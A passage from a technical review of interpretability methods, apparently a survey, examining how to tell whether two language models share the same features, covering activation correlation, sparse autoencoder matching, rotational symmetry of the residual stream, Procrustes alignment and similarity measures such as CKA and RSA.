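Features can be highly universal even when neurons are not. Suppose A and B have the same features but distribute them differently over their neurons. One neuron in A responds to base64 and French, and the most similar neuron in B responds to base64 and Korean. If the three features are uncorrelated and equally strong, half of each neuron's variance comes from base64 and the correlation between the neurons is 0.5. An SAE that separated the features perfectly would find a base64 feature in each model, and the correlation between the two would be 1. More generally, two neurons that each mix $k$ such features and share $s$ of them have a correlation of $s/k$. The median of 0.46 for neurons is about what we would expect if typical neurons shared a little under half of what they respond to.

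This also suggests that neurons that respond to a single feature should be universal, because they have nothing else mixed in that could differ between seeds. The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are usually off and occasionally very active, as a detector for one rare property would be. The inputs to the other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, which is what a sum of many unrelated contributions would produce.

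The two figures aren't comparable, though, since 0.72 is a median and "1 to 5%" is the share of neurons that pass a strict test, which requires an excess correlation above 0.5. Half of A's neurons have a best correlation below 0.46, so almost none of that half could pass. Even a feature at 0.72 would pass only if its baseline were below 0.22. Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeating their test on a dictionary of features, which would show how large the difference is.

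The two medians from Bricken and colleagues aren't a completely fair comparison either. Each feature of A/1 had 4,096 candidate matches in B/1, while each neuron had only 512, which could account for part of the gap. Comparing A/0 with B/0, which have 512 features each, would give features and neurons the same number of candidates.

### Features in a twelve-layer model

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison in a deeper model. The researchers trained SAEs with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, and compared them with SAEs on a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, which changed both the starting weights and the data order. Over 1 million tokens, the mean correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.76. When the second set of SAEs was trained on the *same* model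 instead, the mean was 0.81. This means that much of the gap between 0.76 and 1 would remain even if the two models were identical.

This is broadly consistent with the median of 0.72 in the one-layer models, but it isn't evidence that deeper models are more alike. One figure is a mean and the other a median. Each feature in the deeper models also had more chances of a good match, because the candidates were the 294,912 features of all 12 layers instead of 4,096 features.

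How well features match depends strongly on the kind of feature. In the pairs Wang and colleagues inspected, correlations near 1 mostly belonged to simple features that fire on a particular token. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Complexity ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, showed the same trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that two complex features can respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they fire on each example.

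A high average may therefore partly reflect a large number of single-token features in the dictionary. Like the base64 feature, these are weak evidence for universality, because almost any model that takes tokens as input would distinguish them. Reporting the correlation separately for each level of complexity would be more informative.

Comparing more seeds would also help. Wang and colleagues compared two, and the Pythia runs from van der Wal and colleagues would allow the same measurement across ten. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* uses nine seeds, but it compares directions and reconstructions, and the models' different coordinates affect those comparisons.

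### How best-match statistics can mislead

The highest of thousands of correlations will be fairly high partly because of selection, but random noise contributes little to this. If two unrelated features each fire fairly often, their correlation over $n$ independent tokens has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/6,400 for the 40,960,000 tokens that Bricken and colleagues used. The highest of 4,096 such correlations would typically be below 0.001, or below 0.01 if dependence between neighbouring tokens made the sample effectively a hundred times smaller.

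The larger problem is that a feature's best match may be related to it but different. If A has a feature for French and B has none, the best match might be a feature for Spanish or for accented letters, with a correlation well above zero however large the sample is. The baseline that Gurnee and colleagues used helps with this for neurons, because it also takes the highest of many correlations. For SAE features it would probably be too easy to beat, because a random mixture of thousands of sparse features is active on nearly every token and would correlate only weakly with any one feature. A harder baseline is the feature's highest correlation with any other feature in its own dictionary. If a feature of A has a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in B but 0.70 with another feature of A, the match could easily be a related feature rather than the same one. This baseline is practical, since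 Li and colleagues computed correlations within each image classifier as well as between classifiers.

Subtracting a baseline can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar correction in comparisons between language models and vision models, where the score is the maximum over pairs of layers. The score expected by chance grows with the representations' effective dimension (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary), so the correction can remove a real trend. On the LLaMA-1 language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into −0.85. Excess correlation might have the same problem, in which case GPT-2 medium's low share of universal neurons would not mean that it has less in common with copies trained from other seeds. But size can't explain all the differences in share, because Pythia-160M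 has as many neurons as GPT-2 small and a share less than a third as large.

Several features of A can also have the same best match in B. Suppose A has two base64 features, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with B's only base64 feature and 0.1 with each of B's other features. The best matches average 0.85. If every feature must have its own partner, one of A's two is matched with a feature it correlates with at only 0.1, and the average falls to 0.5. Li and colleagues compared both procedures on their image classifiers. Most neurons had the same partner under both, but where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match.

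One-to-one matching, which Paulo and Belrose used for SAE features, prevents a feature from being counted as the match for several others, but it is too strict when one dictionary has split a feature more finely than the other. A simple compromise is to search in both directions and count the pairs in which each feature is the other's best match. Wang and colleagues point out that the best match is one-directional, and they repeated their main comparison in reverse.

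Rare features cause a different problem because they can match by chance. A feature that is active on one token in a million fires about once in a sample of 1 million tokens. If it fires exactly once, its correlation is 1 with any feature in the other model that fires only on that token in the sample, whatever the two represent. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some such coincidences are likely. Researchers can exclude features with too few active tokens, or choose each match on one half of the text and measure its correlation on the other half. Splitting the text this way removes chance matches but not the related features described above.

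The median also doesn't show how poorly the worst-matched features match. It would be 0.72 if every feature had a correlation of 0.72, but also if just over half did and the rest had no counterpart. A curve showing the share of features above each correlation threshold, like the one Gurnee and colleagues give for neurons, would distinguish these cases.

Bricken and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor matches. The dictionaries may have split the same features differently, or the models may have learned different features. A method that Li and colleagues tried on neurons could help to decide between these explanations. It predicts a unit in one network from a small number of units in the other. If three features from model B's dictionary together reproduce a feature from model A's that none of them matches alone, the dictionaries probably split the same feature differently. If no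 small group does, the feature is missing from B's dictionary and possibly from model B itself.

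## How can feature directions be compared when each model has its own coordinates?

Activation correlation ignores the features' directions. To find out whether an SAE trained on model A would also work on model B, or whether the two models arrange their features in the same way, we have to compare vectors from two different spaces. The cosine similarity between a direction in A and a direction in B has no fixed meaning, because it depends on each model's coordinates, which can differ even when the models compute the same thing.

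For example, suppose A represents base64 by the direction (1, 0) and hexadecimal by (0.6, 0.8). B has the same two features turned by 90°, at (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). The cosines between the models are:

| | Base64 in B | Hexadecimal in B |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 in A | 0 | −0.8 |
| Hexadecimal in A | 0.8 | 0 |

Both true pairs have a cosine of 0, as if they were unrelated, while A's hexadecimal feature looks like a good match for B's base64 feature. Within each model, however, the base64 and hexadecimal features are 53° apart (a cosine of 0.6), so the models differ only in their choice of axes.

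### Changes that leave the function the same

How far two models' coordinates can differ depends on the part of the network. An MLP layer with ReLU neurons computes

$$\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and offset of neuron $j$, and $a_j$ holds its outgoing weights. As we have seen, neurons can swap places. They can also change scale, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. For any positive $\alpha$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying $w_j$ and $b_j$ by $\alpha$ and dividing $a_j$ by $\alpha$ has no effect on the output.

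Suppose a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) over two neurons. Swapping the neurons turns it into (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Making the first neuron's activations ten times as large instead turns it into (6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.70 with the original. Rescaling also changes the angles between features within a model. A second feature at (0.8, −0.6) starts at right angles to the first, but after the rescaling the two are only 12° apart. Two MLP layers that compute the same function can therefore have different angles between their features, in which case no rotation would turn one layer into the other.

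*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes other changes that don't affect the output, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Two networks with the same architecture have the same number of neurons, but they might have different numbers of redundant or unused ones. Any comparison of activations would count this as a difference between the networks.

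The residual stream can be rotated as a whole. The earlier point that any invertible matrix would work holds only without normalisation, and most transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries. The vector (3, 4) has an RMS of 3.54, and rotating it by 90° to (−4, 3) leaves the RMS unchanged. Doubling the first coordinate instead gives (6, 4), which has an RMS of 5.10, so the normalised value of the *second* coordinate changes too. Rotations are still possible with normalisation because, unlike stretching, they preserve length.

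RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which does depend on the axes. Folding removes this dependence from RMSNorm by multiplying the gains into the columns of the next weight matrix instead. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that, once the gains are folded, applying a rotation before RMSNorm and reversing it afterward leaves the network's output unchanged, and uses this symmetry to compress language models.

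Some models, including Pythia, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. But subtracting the mean is linear, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes it as multiplication by the matrix $I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $d$ is the width of the stream. The layers before the normalisation can absorb this matrix, leaving RMSNorm.

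*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves the result for a whole transformer block. Attention scores are dot products between queries and keys, which the model computes from the residual stream. If the weights that read from the stream compensate for the rotation, the scores stay the same and the block's output is the original output, rotated. The queries and keys of each attention head can also rotate together without changing the scores, so each head has its own arbitrary coordinates.

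Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotational symmetry on a working model with 200 million parameters. They gave the model a version of RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates, then multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and it rose by much less than the difference in loss between two models trained from different seeds.

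### Why Adam favours some axes

If the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, a feature should be spread over all of them. Elhage and colleagues expected each coordinate to be about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the feature's length, or 3% in their model, where $d$ is 1,280. Real models don't show this even spread. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. In the 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with values above 6, far into the tails of the distribution.

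Elhage and colleagues measured this without choosing a threshold by using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for heavy tails. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations, so the heavy tails were specific to the original axes.

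They then looked for the cause of the heavy tails. A model trained with the single-gain RMSNorm had tails at least as heavy, so LayerNorm's dependence on the axes is not needed to produce them. Rounding errors could make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates, but a model that relied on this should have performed worse when forced to use mixed coordinates. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their stream was close to 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation. When each layer had a different rotation, the tails almost disappeared.

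This left the optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam, the usual method for training transformers, divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.1). Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it goes along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45°, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78), the step is again along (1, 1), and rotating back gives (1.41, 0), which is a different direction from the original step. Ordinary gradient descent follows the gradient itself, so rotating the coordinates doesn't change its step.

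Elhage and colleagues did not directly test whether Adam causes the axis preference, and they called their conclusion provisional. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested it in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, using a model with 12 million parameters. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 when it was trained with Adam, but stayed near 0 when it was trained to the same loss using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. This is strong evidence that Adam is responsible, at least in small models. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, which complicates the comparison, but it is hard to see why longer training would remove an axis preference.

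Adam's preference makes the axes special, but it doesn't give two models common coordinates. Nothing in the architecture distinguishes coordinate 17 from coordinate 18, so which ones become outliers presumably depends on the seed. Even if every feature sat on an axis, two models would still differ in the order of their axes and in some signs, which we count as a rotation here. Outlier coordinates do have a large effect on some similarity scores.

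### How high a cosine can be by chance

In the two-dimensional example, a false pair reached a cosine of 0.8, which would be extremely unlikely in hundreds of dimensions. If we choose the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is (1, 0, …, 0), their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.044 in 512 dimensions.

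Searching for the best match raises the cosine similarity expected by chance. The highest of 4,096 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.16. In 64 dimensions it would be about 0.44, and in 4,096 dimensions about 0.06. A match threshold of 0.5 is therefore very strict for a wide model and much less so for a toy one.

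If two models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, raw cosines between their features should be near this chance level even when the models share every feature. A raw cosine well above chance suggests that the models' coordinates have something in common, but the SAEs could also cause it. SAEs initialized with the same seed start with identical dictionary directions, and the directions that training hardly moves will still match at the end.

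### Procrustes alignment

Researchers can estimate the rotation between two models and undo it before comparing their feature directions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) traces this use of the method, called Procrustes alignment, to work on word embeddings that used a small dictionary to map the words of one language onto those of another. Comparing neural networks doesn't require a dictionary, because both models can process the same tokens.

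Let $X$ hold model B's activation vectors on $n$ tokens, one token per row, and let $Y$ hold model A's on the same tokens. We want the rotation $R$ that minimises $\lVert XR - Y\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared differences. There are four steps:

1. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean.
2. Form the cross-product matrix $M = X^\top Y$.
3. Compute its singular value decomposition (SVD), $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries.
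4. Drop $\Sigma$ and multiply the other factors to get $R = UV^\top$.

To see why this works, expand the squared distance:

$$\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M)$$

The first two terms don't depend on $R$, so the best rotation is the one that maximizes $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M)$. Substituting the SVD gives $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M) = \sum_i \sigma_i z_{ii}$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values and the $z_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix $V^\top R^\top U$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix can be greater than 1, so the sum is largest when every $z_{ii}$ equals 1, which happens when $R = UV^\top$.

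We can apply this to the two-feature example. Take four tokens, on which the models detect nothing, base64 at strength 2, hexadecimal at strength 2, and both at strength 2:

| Features present | A | A, centred | B | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (−1.6, −0.8) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −1.6) |
| Base64 | (2, 0) | (0.4, −0.8) | (0, 2) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Hexadecimal | (1.2, 1.6) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−1.6, 1.2) | (−0.8, −0.4) |
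| Both | (3.2, 1.6) | (1.6, 0.8) | (−1.6, 3.2) | (−0.8, 1.6) |

The cross-product matrix and its SVD are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-1.92&-2.56\\5.44&1.92\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.447&-0.894\\0.894&-0.447\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}6.4&0\\0&1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.894&0.447\\-0.447&0.894\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the outer factors gives

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying B's base64 direction (0, 1) by $R$ gives (1, 0), and multiplying B's other feature direction (−0.8, 0.6) gives (0.6, 0.8). Both true pairs now have a cosine of 1, and the false pairs have a cosine of 0.6, which is also the cosine between the two features within each model. The match is informative because we fitted $R$ to the activations alone, without using any information about which feature in B should match which in A. If we had fitted it to pairs of features that we already believed to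 match, the fitting itself would partly explain the high cosines.

The models may also differ in scale or width. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) pads the narrower representation with zeros and scales each one to unit size. It also uses a generalised version of the method that rotates several models towards a common average instead of using one as the reference.

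A general linear map would fit the activations at least as well as a rotation, but it could stretch some directions and shrink others, so it may not preserve the angles between features. A rotation also makes SAEs easier to convert. If activations change from $x$ to $xR$, a feature's encoder and decoder directions both change by the same $R$. Under a general map, they would need different changes, because the decoder direction has to transform the same way as the activations, while the encoder direction has to keep its dot products with them.

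Procrustes alignment suits the residual stream better than an MLP layer because it can undo a reordering of neurons, which is a kind of rotation, but not a rescaling of individual neurons. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation first would remove the difference in scale, but it would also amplify neurons that are almost always off.

### Scores that need no alignment

Several other measures compare two models without estimating a rotation. They mostly compare tokens within each model and then check whether the same tokens are similar in both models.

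Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between the matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which hold the dot products between every pair of tokens, when each matrix is read as one long vector (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) popularised the measure and showed that it can be computed from the much smaller cross-product matrix $M$. In the example, the squared entries of $M$ add up to 43.52 and the denominator is also 43.52, so CKA is 1.

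Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of tokens in each model and correlates the two lists, often by rank. Rotation doesn't change these distances, so the RSA score is also 1 in the example.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted combination of A's coordinates and one of B's that correlate as strongly as possible over the tokens. It then repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations $\rho_i$. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first discards each model's low-variance directions because they may be mostly noise.

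Relative representations replace each activation vector with its cosine similarities to the activation vectors of a few chosen anchor inputs. If both models use the same anchors, each new coordinate measures similarity to the same input in both.

In the table, $X$ and $Y$ are centred, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The last three columns show whether the score stays the same when one model's activations change in the way described.

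| Measure | Formula | Rotation or reordering | Equal rescaling of all coordinates | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | $u \cdot v$, for unit directions | No | Yes | No |
| Procrustes score | $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* / (\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2 / (\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
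| RSA | Rank correlation of $\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$ with $\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative representations | $(\cos(x, a_1), \ldots, \cos(x, a_k))$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Mean of the $\rho_i$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Mean of the $\rho_i$ over the retained directions | Yes | Yes | Only if the retained subspace stays the same |

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure can ignore too many changes of coordinates. If a model's activations have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, some linear map can usually send those tokens to any positions. A measure that ignores every invertible linear map therefore gives all such models the same score, whatever they have learned. CCA is one such measure, so with 500 tokens and 512 dimensions, its score would be the same whether or not the models had learned similar features.

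They also argue that a linear map can change the size of directions, which is a real property of the network. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, and their size is fairly consistent between networks trained from different seeds. Rotations, however, make no difference to gradient descent if the starting weights have no preferred direction. Adam weakens this last argument, but the exact symmetry of the residual stream is still a good reason to ignore rotations there.

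The right measure for an MLP layer is less obvious, because CKA is unaffected by rotations that would change what the layer computes but is affected by rescalings of individual neurons that would not. Any measure unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of individual coordinates would also be unaffected by every invertible linear map, since any such map is a combination of the two. Matching neurons by activation correlation suits MLP layers better, because it is unaffected only by changes to the neurons' order and scale.

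Relative representations have been tested less in this role. *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (2026) compares them with Procrustes alignment on the different task of matching images to their captions when separate models process the images and the text. Relative representations did better with 100 anchors or fewer. With 500 anchors, Procrustes alignment ranked the right caption first for 55.5% of images, compared with 26.6% for relative representations. This is plausibly because Procrustes alignment has to estimate the many numbers that define a rotation, so it needs more data but can then use that data better.

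It is hard to say which measure is most accurate because there is no general ground truth for how similar two representations are (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024). Their benchmark, *ReSi*, compares 24 measures on six tests where the right answer is reasonably clear. For example, networks trained on correct labels should resemble each other more than they resemble networks trained on random labels. The test closest to feature universality adds artificial clues to the training data and checks whether a measure can distinguish the networks that rely on them. These networks differ in their training data, so a measure could pass and still miss the subtler differences between networks trained from different seeds.

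### A few strong directions can decide the score

Whole-space scores give more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose two models with 512 dimensions agree perfectly on one direction and are unrelated on the other 511. The shared direction has an outlier's activations, 20 times as large as the others, so its variance is 400 and theirs is 1. It accounts for 44% of the total variance. With unlimited data, the scores would be:

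| Measure | Models agree only on the outlier | Models agree on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Procrustes score | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Mean CCA correlation | 0.002 | 0.998 |

CKA weights each direction by its squared variance, so one outlier direction determines the result. RSA would behave similarly, because the outlier also dominates the distances between tokens. The Procrustes score weights directions by variance, and CCA weights them all equally. None of these weightings is the correct one, but a researcher could defend almost any conclusion about these two models by choosing which single measure to report.

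Kornblith and colleagues see the emphasis on large directions as a strength, because these directions are consistent between networks and useful across tasks. The emphasis is a problem for studying feature universality, because most features are rare. A feature active at strength 10 on one token in a thousand contributes a variance of only 0.1, so whether two models share it has almost no effect on any score that weights directions by variance. Removing the outlier coordinates, or reporting several measures side by side, would at least show how much the score depends on a few directions.

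### Too few tokens make unrelated models look alike

A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, so with too few tokens it will fit noise. With 50 random vectors in each model, for example, the vectors in each set have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another, so a rotation can line up the two sets almost perfectly even though they are unrelated. With many more tokens than dimensions, the Procrustes score for two sets of noise is about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of tokens. For 512 dimensions, this is 0.19 with 10,000 tokens and 0.02 with a million.

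If there are fewer tokens than dimensions, the best rotation isn't unique. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, note that the solution is determined only when the cross-product matrix has full rank. The rotation the SVD returns is arbitrary in directions the tokens don't cover, so a feature absent from the sample may be mapped to an arbitrary direction.

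Yin and Ling study what happens when many noisy observations are each rotated separately to fit the same template. If one aligns images of pure noise to a portrait of Einstein and averages them, the portrait appears. They prove that in the Procrustes case, where the alignment is a rotation, the average has the same principal directions as the template, and that more observations make this false structure more stable instead of removing it. Comparing two models is safer, because all tokens share a single rotation and more tokens do help. But rotating many models onto one reference model and averaging them would introduce the same bias, and adding more models wouldn't remove it.

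CKA scores can also be inflated for unrelated data. For two independent sets of $n$ samples of Gaussian noise with equal variance in all $d$ dimensions, the expected score is about $d/(n+d)$, or 0.33 for 512 dimensions and 1,024 samples. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found this kind of inflation for CKA and Procrustes alignment, but not for RSA, whose score for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width.

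Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, which destroys any real correspondence, and recompute the score. They repeat this at least 200 times and take the 95th percentile of the scores, $\tau$, as the new zero. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If the raw score is 0.60 and $\tau$ is 0.45, the calibrated score is 0.27. When researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, they should calibrate the maximum itself. Shuffling is also valid only if the samples are interchangeable, which neighbouring tokens in a text are not, so for language models it would be better to shuffle whole documents.

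Gröger and colleagues used the method to reconsider a claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes alignment from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84, for a measure of whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours. The correction therefore removed most of the trend in the two global scores, but all the pairs of models remained more similar than chance.

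It isn't clear that width was the reason for the trend, though. Shi and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reduced every model to 128 dimensions and measured the trend again along the BLOOMZ family of language models. In the last layer it went from 0.92 to 0.85, and in the middle layer it did not change at all. As mentioned earlier, the chance level depends on effective dimension. A standard definition, which *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) uses, is

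$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If all 512 directions have the same variance, $\gamma$ is 512. In the example with one outlier it is only 5.2. Repeating the noise calculation with unequal variances gives a chance level of about $\gamma/(n+\gamma)$, so with 1,024 samples it would be 0.005 instead of 0.33. Two models of the same width can therefore need very different corrections, and shuffling each pair's own data is safer than a formula based on width.

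Sampling too few features causes the opposite error, an underestimate of similarity. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* shows that a common estimate of CKA, which corrects only for the number of inputs, can be close to zero for two perfectly aligned representations if the effective dimension is much larger than the number of sampled neurons or features. This mostly affects brain recordings, which cover a small share of the neurons, but it could also affect a comparison based on a small part of an SAE dictionary.

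Another, simpler check for a Procrustes rotation is to fit it on some texts and measure the agreement on others. A rotation that has only fitted noise will not improve the agreement on new texts.

### Similar spaces without the same features

Two models can have different features even when their score is high, the sample is large and no outlier dominates. For example, if models A and B agree on 511 directions, each with a variance of 1, but only A has the rare feature from above, with a variance of 0.1, their CKA would be 0.99999.

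Whole-space scores also don't depend on which directions we call features. Three features at 120° to one another span the same plane as two features at right angles, so a score that compares only the planes can't distinguish them. Models with the same features can also get a lower score because they arrange them differently. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, arranged their features as a square or a pentagon. A score based on activations also gives little evidence about whether a network uses what it represents. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that comparing representations and comparing outputs each give only a partial view of how similar models are.

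In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) apply SVCCA and RSA to the features themselves. Each row of their matrices is the decoder direction of one SAE feature, whereas the usual method has one row per token. Unlike tokens, features don't come already paired across models, so they first pair each feature with its best match by activation correlation. They then use both measures to compare the arrangement of the paired directions, and check the result against random pairings. They report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of language models.

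They explicitly hypothesize that the *spaces* are similar even if the individual features are not, and their method supports no stronger claim. Before scoring, they removed pairs that fired mostly on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five strongest tokens. The scores therefore describe features that already seemed to match. Random pairings are also an easy baseline to beat. If the features for months form a cluster in both models, pairing A's March with B's April would still preserve most of the distances between features, and the RSA score would be well above that baseline.

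For groups of related features, such as those for emotions, Lan and colleagues also ran a harder test by shuffling the pairs *within* the group. This still gives only one score for the whole group. To show that a particular feature is shared, one would have to rotate its direction into the other model's coordinates and check that its closest match also fires on the same tokens.

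## Do the features of two models line up after a rotation?

A direct way to look for shared features is to train an SAE on one model, rotate a second model's activations into the first model's coordinates, and test whether the SAE still works on them. Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, did this with nine Pythia-70m models that differ only in their seed, in the May 2026 preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. McCann concludes that SAE features are universal up to a rotation, and that this rotation is effectively random. The experiments show that the models' coordinates differ and that a rotation removes much of the difference. The evidence about individual features is much weaker, and one reported result contradicts the proposed explanation.

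The residual stream of Pythia-70m has 512 dimensions, and McCann compares the models at seven points along it. The SAEs use ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like those of Bricken and colleagues, with dictionaries eight times as wide as the stream. They are trained and evaluated on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 tokens in all.

McCann also trained two groups of five toy models, each model with about 104,000 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each model takes a sequence of brackets of three kinds and outputs, at each position, the current bracket, the nesting depth, and whether the sequence is still valid. In one group, four of the models use the trained input and output weights of the fifth and keep them frozen. The models in the other group share no weights.

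### One SAE on two models

McCann scores each reconstruction by its explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the mean every time. It can fall below zero even when the two models have exactly the same features, as the earlier example with base64 and hexadecimal shows. Model A has these features at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read their strengths exactly. Model B has the same features turned by 90°. If we apply A's SAE to B without a rotation, we get:

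| Features present in B | Activation vector | Strengths from A's SAE (base64, hexadecimal) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Base64 at 2 | (0, 2) | 0, 2.5 | (1.5, 2) | 2.25 |
| Hexadecimal at 2 | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0, 1.5 | (0.9, 1.2) | 6.25 |
| Both at 2 | (−1.6, 3.2) | 0, 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | 16 |

When the SAE is applied to B's unrotated activations, its hexadecimal feature activates on base64 and its base64 feature never activates. The squared errors add up to 24.5 and the squared distances from the mean to 8, so the explained variance is 1 − 24.5/8 = −2.06. Rotating B's activations before applying the SAE raises the explained variance to 1.

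McCann found the same pattern in trained models:

| | Toy, shared input and output weights | Toy, nothing shared | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV without rotation | Below 0 at every internal point | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| EV after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of the rotation from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 (mean) |
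| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

In Pythia, the uncorrected scores were negative from the third layer on. The rotated scores were best in the middle layers and worst before the first layer, where the activations vary in few directions.

McCann doesn't mention testing the rotations on new text, but overfitting is probably not the main problem. If the fit used all 65,536 tokens, the formula in the previous section gives a Procrustes score of only about 0.08 for two unrelated sets of activations.

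### What does the recovered variance prove?

The explained variance after rotation measures how well A's SAE reconstructs B's rotated activations, not how closely they match A's activations on the same tokens. The score can therefore be high even if the two sets of activations don't match, as long as B's rotated activations lie where A's SAE is accurate.

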